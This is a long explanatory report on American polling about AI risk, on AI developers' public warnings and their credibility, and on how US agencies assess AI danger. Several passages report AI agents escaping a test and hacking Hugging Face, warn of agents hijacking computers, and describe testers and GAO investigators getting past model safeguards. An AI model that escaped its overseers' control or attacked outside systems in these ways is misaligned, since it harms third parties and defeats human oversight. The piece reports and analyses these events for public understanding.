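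Vivid cases can also raise alarm because people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily recall an example, an effect psychologists call availability. In July 2013, shortly before the study, an Asiana Airlines jet crashed in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida killed seven people. The study's participants rated both handguns and general aviation, which is mostly private flying, about two points more catastrophic than the 1978 participants had. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest availability as a cause. However, the plane that crashed was an airliner, and dread of *commercial* aviation had fallen since 1978, more than dread of any other form of transport. Fox-Glassman and Weber link that fall to decades of declining accident rates. A long safety record can apparently outweigh a recent disaster, but autonomous AI agents are too new to have a long safety record.

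Regulation may also calm people. By 2013, people saw pesticides and spray cans as less "unknown" than they had 35 years earlier. Over that time, Congress had tightened the rules on pesticides, and an international treaty had restricted the chemicals in spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. The study cannot show that regulation caused the change, since people had also had those years to get used to both products.

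### Does using AI make people less afraid?

A person may accept a risky technology because it is useful and still consider it just as risky. Weber and other colleagues express this as a simple trade-off:

willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

Here *b* measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. Suppose someone with a *b* of 1 scores AI's benefit at 6 and its risk at 4, so their willingness is 2. If a better chatbot raises the perceived benefit to 8, willingness doubles to 4, but the perceived risk stays at 4. In the 2013 study, perceived risk and perceived benefit were almost unrelated across the 30 items.

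Americans judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. In October's ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society, The Pulse of NH reports. Customers can therefore be satisfied with a developer's products and still want someone to restrain the developer.

People who use AI often are less pessimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative and 9% expected it to be positive. Among heavy users, 29% expected a negative impact and 29% a positive one.

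People who dislike AI may avoid it, so we can't conclude that use reassures people. Between Annenberg's February and March survey and its next one, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users who expected a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%. Some people may have turned against AI and stopped using it, though the groups are small enough for chance to explain much of the change.

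Americans' use of AI and their pessimism about it have both grown. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Knowing more about AI does not reliably reduce concern either. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited about AI, by 12% to 3%, so knowledge may come with stronger feelings of both kinds.

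### Did the Hugging Face incident change opinion?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times. The incident had several of the qualities that produce dread, because the agents had escaped their testers' control and Hugging Face had no say in being targeted. If a single incident can sharply raise alarm about AI without killing anyone, this was a good candidate. In September, public warnings from people inside the AI companies kept the subject in the news.

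Measuring whether opinion moved requires a question that a pollster has asked in the same words before and after July, and Quinnipiac has one. Other sources help to show the longer trend, including Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), on research with Bentley University, and Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) covers the weeks after the September warnings.

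| Answer | Up to July 2026 | After July 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | | Gallup |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | | Pew Research Center |
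| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February to March 2026), 39% (June to July 2026) | | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | | 36% (August), 39% (September) | The Straits Times |
| Unfavourable view of AI | | 51% (September), 45% (October) | Navigator Research |

Quinnipiac University polls show a clear rise in the share of people expecting more harm than good, but it came before the incident. Part of the rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% between April 2025 and March 2026. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 54% to 62% over the same period and was 61% in September. Quinnipiac describes the September result as little changed, and the two-point drop among all respondents is well within the margin of error.

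The share of people worried about losing control of AI did not rise either. In Ipsos polls, 67% of adults in August 2025 expected AI to have uncontrollable consequences, and 62% of voters in October 2026 thought AI could get out of control. The polls used different wording and surveyed different groups, so the five-point drop means little, but they would probably have shown a large increase in alarm.

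Gallup found that the share of people who saw more harm than good in AI rose by eight points, after two years in which opinion had improved. Semafor reported the results in late July, so Gallup probably finished its interviews before most respondents could have heard about OpenAI's agents.

Fear of job losses better explains the rise in alarm in 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities grew from 56% to 70% in the same eleven months, and the share of employed people worried about their own job becoming obsolete grew from 21% to 30%. In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting fewer US jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. These figures do not prove that fear for jobs caused the wider pessimism, but the timing fits, unlike that of the July incident.

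The biggest change in Pew's figures, from 38% to 52%, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it also didn't follow an accident. ChatGPT had just brought AI into ordinary life, and seeing what the technology could do may have alarmed more people than any later report of it misbehaving.

Opinion can still move fast when the issue is local. Among the 1,241 people who answered both Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, a change far too large to be due to chance. Their views of AI's overall impact hardly changed.

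There may still have been a smaller rise in alarm after July, which came with the September warnings and faded by early October. The 39% in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll was the highest since the pollsters first asked the question in March. Navigator then found that opinion had recovered from nine points net unfavourable to one point net favourable within a month. But each change is only a few points, and two readings a month apart can differ by chance.

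The incident could also have had an effect even if the percentages stayed steady. Ruth, the invented nurse, would have told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good. After reading about Hugging Face, she might lie awake, phone her senator and decide her vote on the issue, yet give Quinnipiac the same answer in September. She would be more worried and give the issue more weight, but her answer would not show either change. To detect such changes, pollsters would have to ask the same question about how worried people are, or about their voting priorities, before and after an incident.

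Quinnipiac's results also cannot show what opinion would have been without the incident. Optimism might have grown over the summer, as it did in Gallup's surveys up to 2025, and the news about OpenAI might have offset that growth. The safest conclusion is that one widely reported incident, with no deaths and little visible effect on ordinary people, did not produce a large and lasting rise in the number of Americans who think badly of AI.

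### Young people

Young Americans have become much more negative about AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who say it does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In October's ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

Lack of familiarity can't explain why young adults are more alarmed, because they use AI more than the oldest adults do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 15% of people under 30 had not used it in the past month, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Worry about jobs is a more likely cause. Quinnipiac found in March that 81% of Generation Z, the adults born from 1997 onwards, expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation. The gap was much smaller when Quinnipiac asked about AI in general, with 35% of Generation Z and 31%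 of the oldest very concerned. Young people have most of their careers ahead of them, and Bengio and colleagues describe the first signs of falling demand for labour among early-career workers.

Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. The question covers every company that uses AI, so the result is weaker evidence of attitudes to frontier developers than of attitudes to employers, shops and banks.

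### Are the parties moving apart?

The share of Americans who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has hardly changed since 2023, but the party that was more concerned then is now the less concerned one. The table gives this share by party, with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
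| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Over three years, Republican concern fell by ten points and Democratic concern rose by ten, so the bottom row shows little change. Most of the movement came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties barely changed.

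This is roughly what we would expect if people were following elite cues, which are signals from trusted leaders or parties about what to think on an issue. President Trump favours fast AI development and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Committed Republicans may have followed his lead, while committed Democrats may have become more worried because a cue from a leader they dislike can push them the other way.

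The timing supports only part of this account. Pew interviewed people in June 2026, before the "hoax" remark, so that remark cannot have caused the reversal. Republican concern had also dropped four points by 2024, before Trump returned to office. Trump's earlier support for the industry could explain some of the later movement, but Democrats may also distrust the administration that now oversees AI or worry more about AI's effect on jobs. The share of Democrats who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75% in two years, while the Republican share hardly changed.

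Republicans may also have gone from being more worried than Democrats about the most extreme danger to being less worried, although the evidence is thinner. In a Fox News poll at the beginning of March 2026, Republicans (58%) and MAGA supporters (61%) were more likely than voters as a whole (52%) to worry that AI would take control of humans. By October, an ABC poll found that 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. But the two polls asked about different dangers, and Quinnipiac had already found in March that Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI in general (49% to 28%).

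Politico's September poll found the parties closer together. According to The Blaze, it asked Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters about the risk, and 17% of each group said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk, the totals were 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. The gap was wider on pausing AI development, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted.

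Leaders' positions on AI sometimes cross party lines. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, have both called for federal action on AI, so Republicans who look to both Trump and Bannon get conflicting cues. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump. The two parties' supporters disagreed more on other issues.

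Democrats and Republicans may be moving in the same direction on regulation. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation. An experiment could test more directly whether leaders influence public opinion about AI, by showing a leader's statement to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's.

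## Do developers' warnings about their own products raise alarm or suspicion?

Most industries play down the risks of what they sell, but several AI developers have warned that their own products could be catastrophic. Their warnings are worth listening to because they know those products better than anyone else, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal from what people believe, which is a reason for suspicion.

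### Three warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it published a small version first and withheld the full one until November. It mainly wanted other researchers to discuss when they should hold back their own work. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what effect machine-written text would have.

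Anthropic made a much more specific claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* It wanted them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* adds that German banks consulted the authorities.

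On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, widened the warning to the whole industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, so capabilities had been growing much faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him what a group of misbehaving agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

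Amodei asked every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and promised that Anthropic would do so at once. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He asked for government support where the law made such agreements difficult, and said democratic governments should then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

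Dario Amodei's main competitors agreed with him. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay.

On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for frontier developers. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had also, on its own, delayed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on more capable ones.

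### Sincere, boastful or self-serving?

The simplest explanation is that the developers believe what they say. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before he had a company to promote, and in 2023 he asked the US Senate for testing and audits of AI models. Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, the journalist Reed Albergotti concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". People with no product to sell have given similar warnings. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September, accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

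A sincere warning can still be wrong, as the GPT-2 case shows. Developers who work on a technology every day may overestimate both the harm and the good it can do.

Others see the warnings as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very powerful. Big Technology asks whether "most dangerous" has become a new way of saying "most powerful". When a finance ministry repeats the warning to banks, the company gets publicity it could not buy. Anthropic might also have lacked the computers to serve Mythos to all its customers, and presented a delay it needed anyway as a precaution.

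*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, also finds the timing suspicious. The September essay came ten days before Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5.5 model, and the November sequel came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. But about half of all days from June to November fell within eleven days of a model release or a step towards the stock market listing, so a date picked at random would often have looked suspicious.

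The most serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing rules would burden every developer, but only large, established ones could afford to comply.

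According to the magazine, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The same contract would cost a company that just met California's $500 million threshold for a large developer 40% of its revenue. A smaller company could probably arrange something cheaper, but some of the work, such as testing whether a model can help with weapons, costs about the same no matter who built the model.

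Amodei's November proposals address part of this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would apply the rules only to frontier companies, and he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Limiting the rules to frontier companies would spare small firms, but it would not help a newcomer just becoming able to compete with Anthropic, since the rules would begin to apply at that point.

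Anthropic's private lobbying fits the accusation less well than its critics suggest. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have replaced some state rules and let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of harm above California's threshold for a catastrophe. Such a bill would do little to keep competitors out, but it suggests that Anthropic wanted lighter regulation than its public warnings implied, which is a different reason for distrust.

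Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied to the September essay within a day. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, which told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He said that they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers want reliable models anyway. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow the frontier by slowing themselves. If they refused to do so without new laws, he said, people should conclude that they had wanted the laws all along.

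Donald Trump asked, in effect, when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to mock their business sense, but calling for such regulation is reasonable if they think the alternative is worse. His question is also hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, since rules that would ruin Anthropic can't also be a scheme to enrich it. Vice President JD Vance avoided this contradiction by suspecting a trick without saying what it was. According to Business Standard, he said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

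Amodei could both be frightened of what his company is building and prefer regulation that suits the company. The May CBS poll suggests that many Americans already suspect the companies of mixed motives.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf thinks the question of who gets to set the pace is more important than whether developers are sincere. When Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to leaving the decision with such a company, and his objection would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

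### What it costs to warn

Warnings are easy to give, so it helps to ask what the person giving one stands to lose. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea, known as costly signalling, in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. A signal is credible if sending it requires a sacrifice that only someone telling the truth would find worthwhile.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, says that its new model is dangerous and delays the release. It loses revenue *L*. It gains a benefit *B* from being believed, such as publicity or friendlier laws. If Larkfield really thinks the model is dangerous, it also expects to avoid some harm to itself, *A*, such as lawsuits or a disaster that its staff would have to live with. A sincere Larkfield will delay if *B* + *A* is greater than *L*. A bluffing Larkfield expects no such harm, so it will delay only if *B* alone is greater than *L*.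 The delay therefore tells outsiders something only when

B < L < B + A

Suppose the delay costs $120 million in sales, being believed is worth $100 million, and a sincere Larkfield expects the delay to avoid $80 million of harm. A sincere company would gain $60 million by delaying and a bluffing one would lose $20 million, so only the sincere one delays. If being believed were worth $150 million instead, both would delay and nobody could tell them apart. Even a large cost shows sincerity only if it exceeds what the company gains from being believed.

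This also changes the meaning of Sacks's point about lawsuits. A company that slows down because it fears being sued is not acting out of altruism, but it must believe its product could do serious damage, so its motive is a poor reason to doubt its warning.

By this standard, OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a weak signal. The company was not selling the model in 2019, so withholding it cost almost no revenue, and the announcement brought a lot of attention. The warning may still have been honest, but a laboratory that wanted to boast could have done the same thing.

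Withholding Mythos probably cost much more. Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. In October, Amodei listed this among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Ana Maria Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Outsiders could see the delay but not how much Anthropic would have earned without it. If the company was short of computers, it gave up less than it seemed to. The publicity was also worth a great deal, so the value of the delay as a signal depends on both the lost earnings and the benefit from publicity, which only Anthropic could estimate well.

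Mowshowitz took Anthropic at its word about Mythos partly because the largest technology and cybersecurity companies were about to use the model and would soon have noticed if it were ordinary.

The September essay involved little sacrifice by comparison. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing because developers would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporting a policy that requires no sacrifice can't prove sincerity, though the policy may well be sensible. The promise to admit evaluators carried more risk, because outsiders with an employee's access may find things the company would rather hide. Altman's support was also backed by action. The week before, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, Kathy Gibson reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

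When Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down, he was asking for a costly signal. The request was fair, but a refusal would not have shown that the companies were bluffing. If Larkfield slows down alone, less careful competitors may build the dangerous system anyway. *A* is then too small to justify a large *L*, even for a company that is truly afraid. Amodei could therefore believe everything in his essay and still want a law before slowing down very much.

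In November Anthropic slowed down alone, by six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check the delay. The blogger still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk can make the statement credible even if a company gives up nothing by telling the truth.

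Whether the delay hurt Anthropic is less clear. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy them that day regardless of what Amodei wrote. He also presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them whenever it likes. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter limits on AI than Amodei does, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

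### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic suggested?

Outsiders can test a claim about an existing model, but not a forecast about the next 12 months. At first, few people had the access to Mythos they needed to test Anthropic's claims. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who said it smelled overhyped, since Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. By June, the research group Epoch AI had enough public evidence to review the claims in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

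Epoch distinguishes discovering a weakness in a program from exploiting it, two skills that news reports often treated as one. Exploitation means working out how to use a known weakness, for example by constructing an input that makes the program run an attacker's code. A successful attack needs both skills, and Anthropic had claimed a large improvement in both.

To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen standard tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some commentators had considered the two models equal. Epoch explains that they were often looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos, or at tests so easy for both models that a better model could hardly score higher.

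The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It found that the model was clearly more capable than earlier ones and had improved most in simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence on discovering vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect more spending on the search rather than a better model. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and a company that spends three or four times as much looking for flaws may find three or four times as many with the tools it already had.

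Mythos did less well on curl, widely used software that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly for flaws. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding them. It thinks Mythos's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms overall and recognising which flaws were serious, both of which save experts time.

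Anthropic was right that Mythos was a leap in exploiting flaws, but the public evidence did not establish a comparable leap in finding them. This counts against the view that the warning was only marketing, though an accurate warning can still be good marketing. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. If that is correct, the restriction on Mythos gave defenders roughly six months to prepare.

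### How warnings affect readers

Critics of these warnings often also object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned each participant to read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about its benefits, or nothing. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*.

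Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. On a scale from 1 to 5, the items about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's four-point range. The effect was small, and on a 10-point version of the question it was too weak to rule out chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

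Reading about existential risk did not reliably reduce worry about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, a difference that just missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Every group in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

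The results are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, which they direct at whichever danger is in the news. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of repeated warnings, because participants answered soon after reading a few lines. The items also did not come from a company with shares to sell. To measure suspicion, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning and change only the name of the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave AI experts passages by different authors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. But the passages also make different arguments, so a difference in reactions could be due to the author or to the argument.

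How people react to a warning may depend on what they already know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the general public. But if newcomers are generally easier to alarm, a famous executive's warning will have the most effect on the people least able to judge it.

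Warnings about runaway AI could still distract institutions even if they don't distract readers. A regulator has a limited budget and staff, so time spent on runaway AI can't be spent on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, treats this as an open question that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle. The claim that warnings attract money to AI is also hard to prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that fear and investment grew together because ChatGPT caused both.

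## How do governments judge the danger?

Governments can learn things about an AI developer that its customers cannot, because some can spy on foreign companies and a few test models before the public sees them. Governments still reach very different conclusions. On three successive days in September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, China's minister of state security wrote that AI threatened the country's political system, and Donald Trump told Americans that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax.

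### Where a government's view comes from

Intelligence agencies collect information, much of it secretly, about what foreign states and groups are able and willing to do, and analysts summarize it in written assessments. This method is better suited to developers in rival countries than to domestic ones, because agencies such as the CIA work mainly abroad and face legal limits on watching companies at home.

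State testing institutes examine the model rather than the company. Their staff give it tasks that would be useful to a criminal or a hostile army, and record how often it succeeds. They usually need the developer's consent to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British testers. It reports that in 2025 the American team found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with another trick and take over the computers the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time.

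Officials also depend on what companies tell them. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators about an AI-assisted extortion campaign from August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions. Her description matches a case that Anthropic had made public that month, in which a criminal used its Claude model. If she meant that case, the evidence came from the company whose model the criminal used. American officials also can't count on hearing about every incident. Trump's new AI task force will consider whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

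Political leaders decide how much of the analysts' and testers' findings to believe. They often have firm opinions before they hear from either group, and they appoint the people who run the agencies.

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented American developer, builds a model that can break into well-defended networks. A government tester reports that the model is extremely capable. An intelligence analyst, whose job is to watch foreigners, reports that a Chinese competitor will have something similar within months. Larkfield's chief executive assures a minister that the safeguards work. The president, who thinks safety campaigners are political opponents, concludes that regulating Larkfield would be more dangerous than the model. The four disagree about what to do, but each has answered a different question and none has disputed a fact that another reported.

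### The United States: the intelligence assessment

American intelligence agencies must by law report to Congress every year on threats to the country. The *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March, calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and discusses it first in a chapter on technology. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the assessment and notes that the assessment omits disinformation.

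The agencies explain the danger of rivalry most fully. They call China the most capable competitor in AI and believe that it aims to replace the United States as world leader by 2030, using its large pool of talent, its data, government money and partnerships abroad. They write that other powers' progress is already challenging American economic competitiveness and national security. They also single out advanced chips, because only a few regions can make them and the largest models can't be trained without them.

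They also raise loss of control, but much more briefly. They call it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines, and they warn that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to limit the risk of autonomy before broad deployment. They give no example of a system that escaped control and no estimate of how likely that is. Their AI chapter names no developers.

The treatment is short partly because the agencies concentrate in this document on serious threats over roughly the next year, and a catastrophe that might come in 2032 mostly falls outside that remit. Its brevity doesn't show that American analysts consider such a catastrophe unlikely. The agencies were also writing four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

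Gabbard put the point about control more strongly when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She told the senators that she was giving them the agencies' assessment, not her own opinions.

### The American testers

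The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

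One stated purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand the state of international competition in AI. The same tests can therefore raise different fears. Officials may worry about criminals if an American model does well on hacking tasks, but about China if a Chinese model does.

Outsiders now see little of this work. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Some of CAISI's findings still come out through its partners. In July the British institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they judged to be behind the leading American models at hacking.

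CAISI is also small and unsettled. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

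Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because when test results aren't published, they can't see whether officials suppressed them or acted on them.

CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework in August without publishing it. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as a way of deciding which frontier models can be released, and concludes that Trump is regulating AI while claiming to oppose regulation. A lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus judges that they revealed very little of the framework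 itself.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for Congress and doesn't answer to the president. In spring 2026 it tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by posing as an ordinary user who wanted to plan an attack with explosives or on the electrical grid. All four refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators still got around the safeguards of each and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours.

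Kevin Walsh of the GAO said the chatbots were "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The tests support that claim fairly well, since the companies plainly did not want their products to answer. They are weaker evidence of how much a terrorist would gain. The investigators also used other sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and the GAO accepted Anthropic's point that four tests were too few for statistical significance. The GAO did not measure how far the same people would have got with a search engine, so its tests cannot show how much danger the chatbots added.

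### Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump published six posts about AI on his social network. NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* reports that he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Anews, he also called himself "the Hoax Buster" and considered this hoax wilder than the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam".

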